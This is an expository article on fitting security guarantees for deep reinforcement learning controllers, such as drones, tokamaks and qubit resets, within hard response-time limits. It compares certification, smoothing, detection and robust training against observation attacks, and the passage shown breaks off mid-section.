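# Security guarantees for deep reinforcement learning under hard response-time limits

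## Deadlines, learned policies and attackers

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control something by trial and error. The network receives measurements and outputs an action, the action receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high scores become more common. Engineers have used the method to race drones, hold plasma in place in fusion experiments and reset quantum bits. These controllers often have only milliseconds to act, and sometimes less than a microsecond. As with other neural networks, an attacker who can slightly alter the measurements can sometimes change the action completely. Some defences come with a mathematical proof, but many of these proofs take computing time that the controller needs in order to act.

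### A policy and a false reading

A warehouse cart is rolling towards a pallet at one metre per second. It measures the distance to the pallet ten times a second, and each time it either continues, which brings it 10 cm closer, or brakes, which ends the run. It needs 40 cm to stop.

The policy is the trained network that maps each observation, here the distance reading, to an action. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, point out that an observation may differ from the true state of the world simply because a sensor is imprecise.

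Suppose the designer gives the cart 1 point for each step forward, 0 for braking in time and −100 for hitting the pallet. The cumulative reward, or return, is the sum of these points over the run. Designers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1 the cart's return is a plain sum. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

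Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

At a true distance of 48 cm, braking has a Q-value of 0. Continuing earns 1 point but leaves the cart 38 cm from the pallet, too close to stop, so continuing has a Q-value of 1 − 100 = −99. At 52 cm, continuing earns 1 point and leaves the cart at 42 cm, where it can still brake in time, so continuing has a Q-value of 1 and braking has a Q-value of 0. A well-trained policy therefore continues on readings of 50 cm or more and brakes below that.

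In an observation attack, the attacker tampers with the policy's input at run time, usually within a stated size limit, written ε (epsilon). Suppose ε is 5 cm, the pallet is 48 cm away, and the attacker makes the sensor report 52 cm. The policy outputs "continue", which is the right action for 52 cm, and the cart hits the pallet. The network has worked as trained, but the 4 cm error in the reading has reduced the return from 0 to −99.

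In general, the attacker replaces an observation *o* with some *o′* for which ‖o′ − o‖ ≤ ε, where ‖o′ − o‖ is the size of the change and ε is its limit. For a camera, the limit often applies to the brightness of each pixel. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as the five usual targets. Observation attacks matter most for timing, because the false reading arrives while the controller is running and a defence that examines it has to work before the next action is due.

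### Deadlines, and how long a computation can take

The control period is the fixed interval between one action and the next, which is 100 ms for the cart. Latency is the time from taking an observation to carrying out the action chosen from it. A system can have a short period and a long latency. The cart moves 1 cm every 10 ms, so with a latency of 50 ms it is 5 cm from its observed position when it carries out the action, even without an attacker.

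A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a system failure, however good the late action is, and soft if a late action is only worth less. Which kind applies depends on the system being controlled. Deadlines are close to hard in a tokamak, the ring-shaped vessel that holds fusion plasma in a magnetic field. The plasma instabilities described in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) can grow within milliseconds. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues used a policy that acted every 0.1 ms to stabilise a plasma whose vertical instability had a growth rate above 1.4 kHz. If that rate is exponential, an uncorrected displacement grows by about 15% in one control period and about fourfold in ten.

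If a tokamak's controller loses control of the plasma's height, the resulting electromagnetic loads can threaten the structure of the machine, and a control action that arrives afterwards is no use. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, report that 95 of 251 recent discharges on that machine ended in a disruption, and that vertical displacement accounted for 77% of the causes. They do not blame late control actions for these.

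Deadlines are less strict for a robot arm fitting a peg into a hole. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-based policy on a real arm. It inserted the peg in 85% of attempts, but only 22% of attempts succeeded on the first grasp. An arm that can drop the peg and pick it up again can probably tolerate an occasional late command. The same arm might have a hard deadline for stopping when it works next to a person.

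Latency also varies from one decision to the next, a variation called jitter. The quadrotor in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) had a median inference time of 1.06 ms on a workstation graphics card. The video link added a variable delay, and 30.51% of the received frames were dropped. The drone still succeeded in 84% of its 25 test flights, so this task tolerated the gaps. A hard deadline requires an upper bound on latency, which a median does not provide.

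That number is the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. Measurements alone don't establish this bound, since the next input may take longer than any measured so far. Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024), in *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*, explain why ordinary processors are a poor fit when the limit is a few microseconds. Caches and layers of software between the program and the chip add delay, which varies enough to cause unpredictable violations of the limit. The group moved its policy to a device that combines programmable logic, where the designer controls the timing of each operation, with an accelerator for neural-network arithmetic. When they compared networks of different sizes, they embedded the small ones in a larger one and switched off the spare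 weights, which kept the number of computations and the latency constant.

### The time budget

If each decision has to finish before the next one starts, four things must fit into one control period:

sensing + inference + defence + actuation ≤ control period

Inference here means running the policy network once. Defence means whatever extra computation checks the input, certifies the action or replaces it. Here is the budget for a 10 ms period, with invented but plausible figures:

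| Stage | Typical time | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 2.0 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Inference | 1.0 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Actuation | 2.0 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Left for the defence | 5.0 ms | 2.0 ms |

A defence that runs the policy network again on altered copies of the input, one after another, has time for five extra runs if each step takes its typical time. In the worst case it does not have time for even one, because a single run may take 2.5 ms and only 2.0 ms remain. A hard deadline must be met even in the worst case, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. A 10 ms period means 100 decisions a second, so a defence that finishes on time in 99.9% of cases is late about once every ten seconds.

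*Realizing a deep reinforcement learning agent discovering real-time feedback control strategies* (Reuer, Landgraf and colleagues, 2022) describes the best documented case of a timing budget, which is also one of the fastest. The researchers trained a policy to put a superconducting quantum bit, or qubit, into its lowest-energy state. The qubit loses its quantum phase in about 2 µs, so the loop must be fast. In each cycle, the electronics read out the qubit for 256 ns, the signal chain takes another 451 ns, and a pulse that flips the qubit lasts 60 ns, for a total of 767 ns. The researchers set the cycle at 856 ns, which left 89 ns spare, or 37 ns when the policy could also use a longer pulse for a third energy level.

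The neural network takes only 48 of the 451 ns. Converting the signal to digital form takes 160 ns, generating the output pulse 107 ns, preparing the data on the chip 88 ns, and travelling through the cables about 40 ns. Making the network twice as fast would shorten the minimum cycle by around 3%.

The 48 ns figure is a little misleading, because most of the network runs while the measurement is still coming in. Each layer takes in new data as it arrives, and only the last layer has to wait for the end. A defence that needs the whole measurement before it can start would have to fit into the spare 37 to 89 ns.

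The inequality has an exception when the hardware works on several decisions at once. In the accelerator experiment by Scomparin and colleagues, the policy kicks a bunch of electrons on every trip around a storage ring, roughly every 0.4 µs, but the whole loop has a latency of 2.8 µs. About seven revolutions therefore pass between a measurement and the kick computed from it. For a loop like this, two conditions replace the single inequality. The hardware must be able to start a new decision every period, and the total latency must stay within what the physical system can tolerate. A defence can be added to such a loop without reducing the rate of actions, but it still lengthens the delay between each measurement and the resulting action.

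### How fast real controllers run

A drone policy's inference time can be much shorter than its control period. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) covers a quadrotor policy that takes 7 µs to evaluate and a separate racing policy that ran at 100 Hz and beat world-champion pilots. A 7 µs network would use less than a thousandth of the 10 ms period at 100 Hz, leaving time for over a thousand more evaluations if sensing and actuation took no time. This spare time shrinks quickly when the network has to process camera images.

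The choice of defence also depends on where the policy runs, because a defence that is trivial for a desktop computer could be too demanding for a drone's small flight controller. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a desktop computer sent the racing drones their commands, and 42 motion-capture cameras supplied their positions. The drone in *MonoRace* (2026) carried everything on board. Its control network, three layers of 64 neurons, ran at 500 Hz on the flight controller, and the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

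| System | Control period | Where it ran | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, camera input | 100 ms | Real arm in a laboratory | Yin and colleagues |
| Drone racing against other drones | 20 ms | Real drones in an indoor arena, computed off board | *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* |
| Drone racing, on-board vision | 10 ms | Real races against champion pilots | *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* |
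| Drone racing, single camera | 2 ms | Real competition, computed on board | *MonoRace* |
| Plasma shape and position, TCV tokamak | 0.1 ms | Real plasma experiments | Degrave and colleagues |
| Plasma height, EXL-50U tokamak | 0.1 ms in the simulator | More than ten real discharges, within set time windows | Xing and colleagues |
| Qubit reset | 0.856 µs | Real qubit in a laboratory | Reuer and colleagues |
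| Electron beam, Karlsruhe storage ring | About 0.4 µs | Real accelerator | Scomparin and colleagues |

Every system in the table ran on physical hardware, but in experiments and races rather than everyday service. On EXL-50U, the learned policy had control only during a set window, and the normal control system had control outside it. The main results are lap times, tracking errors and success rates. They are evidence that learned policies can meet these deadlines, but not that they can do so while someone tampers with the sensors.

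When response times are shortest, the time limit shapes the whole design. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) treats feedback as a separate class, in which limits of microseconds to milliseconds dominate and the policy has to run on dedicated hardware close to the actuators. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) makes a similar point about qubits, where the cycle should ideally stay under a microsecond. Degrave and colleagues dealt with the limit by training with two networks: an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic could be large and have a memory of past inputs because it never had to run on the tokamak. The actor had four layers because it had to run with real-time guarantees. Computation during training adds no delay when the policy acts, and several of the defences rely on this.

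### What a guarantee can promise

"Robust" can mean several different things. The weakest meaning is resistance to tested attacks. If engineers try a thousand false readings on the cart's policy and none causes a crash, they have shown only that those thousand readings don't cause one. A cleverer attacker may find one that does, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that networks with state-of-the-art defences can still fall to more sophisticated attacks.

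A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every attack within the stated limit. The simplest kind covers a single action, and its certified radius is the largest perturbation for which that action is proven not to change. Suppose the cart's action is "continue" for every sensor reading down to 50 cm. At a reading of 80 cm, the radius is 30 cm, so an attacker limited to 5 cm cannot have changed the action. At 52 cm, the radius is only 2 cm, so the action cannot be certified against the same attacker.

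A certified radius guarantees that the policy's action won't change when the reading changes by less than that radius, but the action may still be wrong. A policy that outputs "continue" for every reading has an unlimited certified radius, yet a vehicle running it would hit a pallet in its path.

A lower bound on cumulative reward covers the whole run. With honest readings, a cart that starts 98 cm from the pallet continues five times and brakes at 48 cm, for a return of 5. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 5 cm can make it continue once more and crash, for a return of 5 + 1 − 100 = −94. If the policy's braking threshold is raised from 50 to 55 cm, the attacker can no longer cause the crash, because at a true distance of 48 cm it can report at most 53 cm and the cart brakes. The worst the attacker can then do is report 58 cm as 53 cm, which makes the cart brake one step early,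 so the return from this starting point is at least 4.

A reward bound is useful only to the extent that the reward distinguishes safe outcomes from unsafe ones. If the designer had set the crash penalty to −1, the attacked run with the old threshold would have scored 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, the same as a clean stop.

The strongest guarantee is that the system never reaches an unsafe state. With the threshold at 55 cm, the cart continues only if the reading is at least that. The true distance is then at least 50 cm, and after the next step at least 40 cm, which is enough to stop. The same argument applies at every step, so the guarantee holds for runs of any length that begin at least 40 cm away. The argument depends on the network, a model of the cart (10 cm per step, 40 cm to stop), and the assumption that every decision arrives on time.

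A safety proof does not imply stable actions, nor do stable actions imply safety. At a reading of exactly 55 cm, the slightest change in the reading flips the cart's action, so the certified radius is zero, but both actions are safe there. A system's actions can also be stable but unsafe.

Guarantees also differ in how certain they are. An absolute guarantee holds for every perturbation within the limit, while a probabilistic one holds with a stated confidence or probability. Randomized smoothing, for example, adds random noise to the input and averages the network's outputs. The average comes from a finite number of samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is up to 1% per decision, a controller acting ten times a second could produce six invalid certificates a minute. A designer might instead prove that the cart avoids a crash in 99% of runs, but that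 percentage is not comparable to the first because it reflects uncertainty about how the cart and the pallet behave, not sampling error.

Even an absolute guarantee holds only under its assumptions. If the attacker can shift the reading by 6 cm instead of the assumed 5 cm, the proof no longer applies. A true distance of 49 cm can then read as 55 cm, and the cart continues.

### Four ways to fit a guarantee into the period

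Researchers have taken four approaches to getting a guarantee without missing the deadline. Some establish the guarantee before deployment, through training and offline proof, so that the controller does no extra work at run time. Others certify each decision as the controller makes it, and look for certificates that can be computed within the control period. A third group leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate safety guard, which checks each action and switches to a simple fallback when the action could lead to an unsafe state. A fourth group makes the network smaller and faster, so that both the action and the proof take less time to compute.

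## Why strong guarantees take time

All four approaches assume that strong guarantees are slow to compute. Wu and colleagues write in their survey that policies in high-security settings must decide within extremely short windows, and that existing defences often struggle to combine strict guarantees with efficient inference, but they give no run time for any defence. Their only citation for these claims is *A multi-hierarchical interpretable method for DRL-based dispatching control in power systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), whose title is about explaining a grid controller's decisions and doesn't mention attacks or response times.

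The survey's sentence is therefore closer to an informed opinion than to a finding. Wu and colleagues complain elsewhere that researchers who evaluate defences give too little attention to computing demands and real-time requirements, which may be why the survey had no figures to cite. They also write that adversarial training, which exposes the policy to attacks while it learns, increases the computation needed for inference as well as training. That seems wrong for the basic method, because the finished network is no larger than before and still runs once per decision.

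Better support for the claim comes from complexity theory, which explains why exact proofs can take so long, and from the number of network runs a sampled certificate requires.

### Exact verification

Many policy networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

An exact verifier takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of bad outputs, and determines whether any permitted input leads to a bad output. If none does, the policy has an absolute certificate for those inputs.

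Suppose the warehouse cart's network computes a score from the distance reading *d*, in centimetres, and the cart continues if the score is zero or more:

score(d) = ReLU(d − 40) − ReLU(d − 60) − 10

If the sensor reads 52 cm and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 5 cm, the true distance d could be anywhere from 47 to 57 cm. Throughout that range the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the score is d − 50 and the verifier only has to check the two ends. At 47 cm the score is −3, so the action could change and the verifier issues no certificate.

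At a reading of 62 cm, the range is 57 to 67 cm. The second ReLU switches on at 60 cm, so the verifier now has two cases to check. Below 60 cm the score is d − 50, which is at least 7, and above 60 cm it is always 10. The cart continues in both cases, so the action has a certificate.

Each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases to check. A network with three layers of 64 ReLUs, the size of the *MonoRace* drone's control network, has 192 ReLUs and up to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, on–off patterns. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of these patterns because a small change to the input leaves most ReLUs in the same state. There are at most 4,096 cases if 12 ReLUs can switch, and about a billion if 30 can. The time to verify a decision can therefore vary greatly from one observation to the next, even with the same network and attack limit.

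*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) formalizes this argument by proving that finding a bad input is NP-complete. The problem belongs to the class NP because, once someone guesses which ReLUs are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a computer can solve these in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Because the problem is also NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

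A certificate must show that no bad input exists. Anyone can confirm a bad input by running the network on it once, but there may be no comparably short proof that none exists.

The result covers the questions that arise when verifying a controller. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) extends it to any statement that some input satisfies a combination of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, such as "some reading within 5 cm gives braking a higher score than continuing."

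Verification remains hard even when the network is shallow or narrow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is hard for networks with two layers, by restating a graph-partitioning problem as a question about such a network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, provided they can be deep. The proof chains together copies of a small network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Some input then produces a bad output exactly when some input makes the machine accept within a given number of steps.

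These theorems describe how worst-case verification time grows across all possible networks. They don't show that any particular policy is slow to verify, and a small one may take milliseconds on every observation it receives. But the only worst-case bound that holds for every network of a given size is far too large to be useful for a hard deadline. To meet the deadline, an engineer can stop the verifier when time runs out and treat the action as uncertified, but the controller then has no guarantee for the observations that were hardest to analyse.

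### Certifying an action by sampling

Randomized smoothing replaces this search with a fixed number of network runs, so its computing time is much easier to predict. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, a different group from the authors of the survey, adapted the method from image classifiers to policies that choose the action with the highest Q-value. Their algorithm for certifying single actions, LoAct, works as follows:

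1. Before deployment, the designer runs the policy for a while and records the lowest and highest Q-values, Vmin and Vmax.
2. For each observation, the algorithm makes *m* copies and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
3. The network computes the Q-values for every copy. The algorithm clips any value outside the range from Vmin to Vmax, then averages the values for each action.
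4. The controller takes the action with the highest average, a₁. The runner-up is a₂.
5. The algorithm computes a margin for sampling error: Δ = (Vmax − Vmin) √(ln(1/α) / 2m)
6. If the average for a₁ exceeds the average for a₂ by at least 2Δ, the algorithm issues a certificate. Otherwise the controller still takes a₁, but without one.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of bounded random numbers. It guarantees that an average of *m* samples overshoots its true mean by more than Δ with probability at most α, and the same holds for undershooting. To get the certified radius, let p₁ be the average for a₁ minus Δ, and p₂ the average for a₂ plus Δ, both rescaled so that Vmin is 0 and Vmax is 1. Then

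r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1.

The formula works because averaging over noise prevents the result from changing abruptly. Two nearby observations produce largely overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so their averages must be similar. *CROP* proves that σΦ⁻¹ of the rescaled average changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in the observation. An attack of size δ can therefore lower the converted value of a₁ by at most δ and raise that of a₂ by at most δ. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2δ, so the radius is half the gap.

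At run time the controller has only the current reading, which an attacker may have altered. If the radius around that reading is larger than the attacker's limit, the unaltered reading lies within it, and the smoothed policy would have chosen the same action for it.

Suppose σ is 5 cm, α is 0.05, and the two averages lie at 60% and 50% of the value range. With unlimited samples, the radius would be 0.63 cm. The safety margin for finite sampling reduces it to 0.48 cm with 10,000 samples and to 0.14 cm with 1,000. With 100 samples, there is no certificate. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) describe the same effect in image classifiers, where this margin makes the reported radius smaller than the true one.

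The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, which may choose different actions from the original network. A designer therefore can't run the original network for speed and still rely on the certificate. The average that supports the certificate also selects the action, so the controller can't act until that average has been computed.

In tests on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, *CROP* used 10,000 noisy copies for every step and set α to 0.05. Running these copies took 2 to 9 seconds per step on desktop graphics cards, depending on how busy the server was. A complete test of ten games, each 500 steps long, took 2.5 to 12.5 hours. A simulator can pause this long between moves, but even 2 seconds is 200 times as long as a 10 ms control period. The 2 to 9 second range also describes typical conditions on a shared server, not the worst-case execution time.

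### How many samples fit into a control period

Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, close decisions are expensive to certify. If *g* is the gap between the top two averages as a fraction of the value range, LoAct can issue a certificate only if

m ≥ 2 ln(1/α) / g²

The table below uses α = 0.05 and assumes that one network run takes 0.25 ms, with the runs following one another.

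| Noisy copies (m) | Smallest gap that can earn a certificate | Time for all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39% of the value range | 10 ms |
| 100 | 24% | 25 ms |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 250 ms |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 2.5 s |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 25 s |

A 10 ms period has room for 40 runs of the network if nothing else takes any time. In the worst-case column of the earlier time budget, sensing and actuation take 5.5 ms, which leaves 4.5 ms, enough for 18 runs. With 18 runs, the best action would have to lead by 58% of the value range.

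These gaps are also the bare minimum, since a gap of exactly 2Δ gives a radius of zero. To cover the cart's 5 cm attack with noise of σ = 5 cm, Φ⁻¹(p₁) and Φ⁻¹(p₂) must differ by at least 2. If p₁ and p₂ are equally far from the middle of the value range, they must be at least 68% of the range apart. A smaller gap is enough near either end of the range. For example, a gap of 39% covers the attack when p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 60%.

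More noise increases the radius for a given gap, but it also blurs the observation. Súkeník and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy in classifiers. For a policy, the right amount of noise depends heavily on the task and the training. In *CROP*'s experiments, where pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most policies playing Pong. On Freeway, the best value for an ordinarily trained policy was about 0.1. A policy from RadialRL, a training method that prepares the network for worst-case perturbations, worked best at 1.0 and reached a certified radius of 1.6. That radius limits the change to the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

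Extra noise can't fully make up for too few samples. With 40 samples, the formula caps the radius at 0.87σ, even if the best action gets the highest possible value and the runner-up the lowest in every noisy copy. With 10,000 samples, the cap is 2.25σ.

The cart's reward design can make its safe decisions harder to certify, because the crash penalty that teaches it to be careful also widens the range of Q-values. If every run starts less than a metre from the pallet, the Q-values range from −99 for a crash to 5 for the longest safe approach, a span of 104 points. At a reading of 65 cm, continuing is worth 2 points and braking 0. Ignoring the small effect of the noise on the averages, this gap is 1.9% of the range, which is too small to certify with 10,000 samples and would require about 16,000.

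The designer could clip the Q-values at −5 instead of −99. The range would shrink to 10 points, the gap would become 20% of that range, and 150 samples would be enough. The certificate would still be valid, because it applies to whichever clipped policy the controller runs, but that policy would be less cautious. At a reading of 55 cm with σ = 5 cm, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 50 cm, where continuing causes a crash. The averages favour braking by about 15 points with the full penalty, but slightly favour continuing with the clipped one.

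Batching helps a great deal because the noisy copies all go through the same network independently. Suppose a graphics card can process 1,000 copies together in 2 ms. It can then process 5,000 in a 10 ms period, which reduces the smallest gap from 39% to 3.5%. It can complete two batches in the worst-case budget of 4.5 ms, which gives a gap of 5.5%.

But the required gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so hardware that processes a hundred times as many in the same period reduces the gap only tenfold. Once a graphics card's processing units are all busy, larger batches take proportionally longer. A small flight controller has far less parallel hardware, so it may have to process most of the copies in sequence. Methods that need fewer samples, or that replace sampling with bounds that are quick to calculate, belong to the approach of certifying each decision as the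 controller makes it.

### Confidence over a whole run

A certificate with α = 0.05 may sound fairly reliable, but a controller issues many of them. *CROP* gives the confidence that all of them are valid as

(1 − α)^N

where N is the number of steps at which the attacker could interfere. The paper states this for a different algorithm, one that certifies the reward of a whole run, but the same multiplication applies to a series of single-action certificates, because each step uses fresh noise. With α = 0.05, the confidence is 60% after 10 attacked steps and 36% after 20. At 100 decisions a second, it is 0.6% after one second.

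The 5% figure is a little optimistic. LoAct needs a lower limit for the best action and an upper limit for the runner-up, and each limit can fail with probability α, so the chance of a wrong certificate could be as high as 10%.

The decay is less serious than it looks, partly because a wrong certificate need not lead to a wrong action. *CROP* also says that attackers can usually tamper with only a few steps, which would keep N small. That may be true of an attacker with brief access to a sensor, but someone who controls the sensor can falsify every reading.

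Even then, high confidence takes relatively few extra samples, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/α. To be 99% confident in all 100 certificates issued in one second, the designer needs an α of about 0.0001, which takes three times as many samples as an α of 0.05. For a full hour at the same rate, or 360,000 decisions, the factor is about six. Halving the gap between the best two actions, by comparison, takes four times as many samples, so a small gap is usually the bigger problem.

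### Ensembles, detectors and input cleaning

Many defences guarantee less and run much faster. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters meant to repair an observation before the policy receives it. The first adds a little random noise. The second is an autoencoder, a small network that has learned to compress and reconstruct normal observations. The third uses principal component analysis, which keeps the main patterns in the data and discards the rest. The defence averages the three results and runs the policy once.

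The researchers tested the filters in a driving simulator, where each observation was a table of 25 numbers describing nearby vehicles. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which moves every number by ε in whichever direction hurts the policy most. In the highway task, the attack raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Each filter alone reduced it to about 0.25, and the ensemble of all three reduced it to 0.09. In a simpler merging task, the attack raised the rate from 0.01 to 0.69, and the ensemble reduced it to 0.02.

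Mohan and colleagues describe the defence as suitable for real-world deployment but report no run times. Going by the layer sizes, the autoencoder needs roughly 23,000 multiplications and the principal component filter at most 1,250. Together, they need a little more than twice the work of running a network with three layers of 64 neurons on the same input. At a billion multiplications a second, this would take about 24 µs. Cleaning a camera image would take far longer, because even a small image has thousands of pixels.

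The defence is fast but has no proven guarantee. The attack used in the tests targeted only the policy and ignored the filters. An attacker who knows about the filters can include them in the gradient calculation, and the experiments don't test the defence against such an attack. Mohan and colleagues list stronger attacks as future work.

An ensemble can also consist of several complete policies that vote on the action. If each policy takes 0.25 ms, running five in sequence takes about 1.25 ms. If they run in parallel, the controller waits for the slowest. A vote among five policies takes much less computation than processing 10,000 noisy copies, but the vote alone doesn't prove that an attacker can't mislead the majority.

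Detectors look for signs of an attack instead of repairing the input. A detector can run alongside the policy without delaying the action, but then the policy may act on a false reading before the alarm comes. If the controller waits for the detector's result, every action is delayed.

Some detectors also need several observations before they can produce a result. Wu and colleagues describe AD3, which compares the policy's recent sequence of actions with the patterns it showed before deployment. They report that it is less sensitive to infrequent attacks and can raise many false alarms in short tasks, which give it few actions to compare. On the warehouse cart, a detector that needs ten observations would take a second, during which the cart travels a metre, and one false reading at 48 cm is enough to cause a crash.

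Other detectors check each observation separately. One in the survey applies principal component analysis and flags observations that fit the normal patterns poorly, which should need little computation. Wu and colleagues give no run times for any of the detectors they review, so readers can't tell from the survey which ones would finish within a given control period.

Cleaning inputs with a diffusion model is likely to be slower than cleaning them with a small autoencoder. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little of the noise at a time. To clean an observation, the defence adds noise intended to mask the attacker's changes, then runs the denoising network repeatedly. The added latency is roughly the number of denoising steps multiplied by the time for one. With ten steps of 2 ms each, cleaning takes 20 ms, twice the 10 ms period. Batching can't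 shorten this, because each step starts from the result of the last.

Using fewer denoising steps saves time but may leave more of the attack in place or remove details that the policy needs. Denoising by itself gives no certificate. A designer could combine it with randomized smoothing, but would then have to denoise every noisy copy of the input. With 40 copies, ten steps per copy and 2 ms per step, denoising alone would take 800 ms if the copies ran one after another.

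## The case for settling the guarantee before deployment

A control period limits only the work done between an observation and the resulting action. A verifier that needs an hour can't run inside a 10 ms period, but an engineer can run it before the controller goes into service. Supporters of this approach do the slow work in advance by changing how the network learns, testing it over thousands of simulated runs, or proving a property of the network and the machine together. At run time, the controller does little or nothing beyond computing its ordinary action.

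For the fastest controllers, settling the guarantee before deployment may be the only approach that fits within the time limit. The qubit controller built by Reuer and colleagues has 37 to 89 ns to spare in each cycle, and a defence that only changes the network's weights uses none of it. The network performs the same operations as before, so an existing bound on its worst-case execution time still holds. A failed proof also does less harm before deployment, because engineers can retrain the network or add a safety margin, whereas a controller whose certificate fails at run time still has to act.

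### Training against the worst case

Training adjusts a network to minimise a number called the loss. Robust training adds a term to this loss that grows when a small change to the observation could change the network's action.

Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues (2020) developed one such term, the SA-MDP regulariser, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The name is short for "state-adversarial Markov decision process". For a network that outputs Q-values, the term is essentially

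penalty(o) = max over o′ of [ max over a ≠ a\* of Q(o′, a) − Q(o′, a\*) ]

Here a\* is the action the network prefers at the unaltered observation *o*, and *o′* is any observation within ε of *o*. The penalty is positive if some permitted change makes the network prefer another action. Once a\* leads by a set margin at every *o′*, a larger lead does not reduce the penalty further.

Suppose the warehouse cart has its original 50 cm threshold and an attacker can shift its readings by 5 cm. At a reading of 80 cm, "continue" scores higher than braking at every distance from 75 to 85 cm, so the penalty is negative. At 52 cm, the range extends down to 47 cm, where braking scores 99 points higher, so the penalty is 99. Training can't eliminate every penalty, because a policy that sometimes continues and sometimes brakes must switch somewhere, but it can move the switch to a distance where both actions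 are safe.

Finding the worst *o′* exactly is as hard as exact verification, so SA-MDP has two approximate versions. The PGD (projected gradient descent) version repeatedly moves the observation in the most damaging direction while keeping it within the limit, but it may miss the worst case. The CVX version uses a convex relaxation, a simplified description of the network, to compute an upper bound on the penalty, but this bound can be too pessimistic.

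*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Weng and Daniel, 2020) introduced RADIAL-RL, which uses guaranteed limits on a network's outputs to compute an upper limit on the training loss under attack. It then trains the network to reduce that upper limit. In the version that Wu and colleagues evaluated in *CROP*, the maximum attack size rose steadily during training from zero to 1/255 of the pixel range.

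Neither penalty directly measures how much reward a changed action will lose later in the run. WocaR-RL, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), trains an additional network to estimate the return under the worst attack. For each next state, it works out which actions the attacker could force and assumes the most damaging one. If the cart continues at 58 cm, it reaches 48 cm, where the attacker can make it continue again and crash. Continuing at 58 cm has an ordinary value of 1 point but a worst-case value of 1 − 99 = −98. Training on both values encourages the cart to brake at 58 cm, or to brake more reliably at 48 cm.

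*CROP* compared several of these training methods on Freeway and Pong. On Freeway, standard training, training with random noise and ordinary adversarial training all produced small certified radii, which barely grew when Wu and colleagues increased the smoothing noise. RADIAL-RL had the largest radii for noise levels up to 1.0. Both SA-MDP versions kept improving up to a noise level of 4.0, where their radii exceeded 2.0. On Pong, SA-MDP (CVX) did best. Robust training therefore seems to help the network tolerate the noise that a smoothing certificate requires, although the best method depends on the game.

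Training reduces an average penalty over the observations the policy has visited. The penalty can still be large at one of them, and training alone guarantees nothing about observations the policy has not visited. Even a valid bound computed during training applies only to the weights at that moment, and the next update changes them.

The *CROP* results on Pong show how much robustness can vary within one game. The certified radius rises as the ball flies back towards the policy's paddle, then falls sharply when the opponent misses and the ball disappears. The pattern is similar for all the training methods. The low radius probably does little harm when there is no ball to hit, but a good average doesn't guarantee a large radius in every frame. The designer has to examine the finished policy to obtain a guarantee.

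### Certifying the return of a whole run

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use random noise without running the network thousands of times per decision. Their controller adds one fresh noise sample to each observation and runs the policy once:

action = π(o + δ), where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

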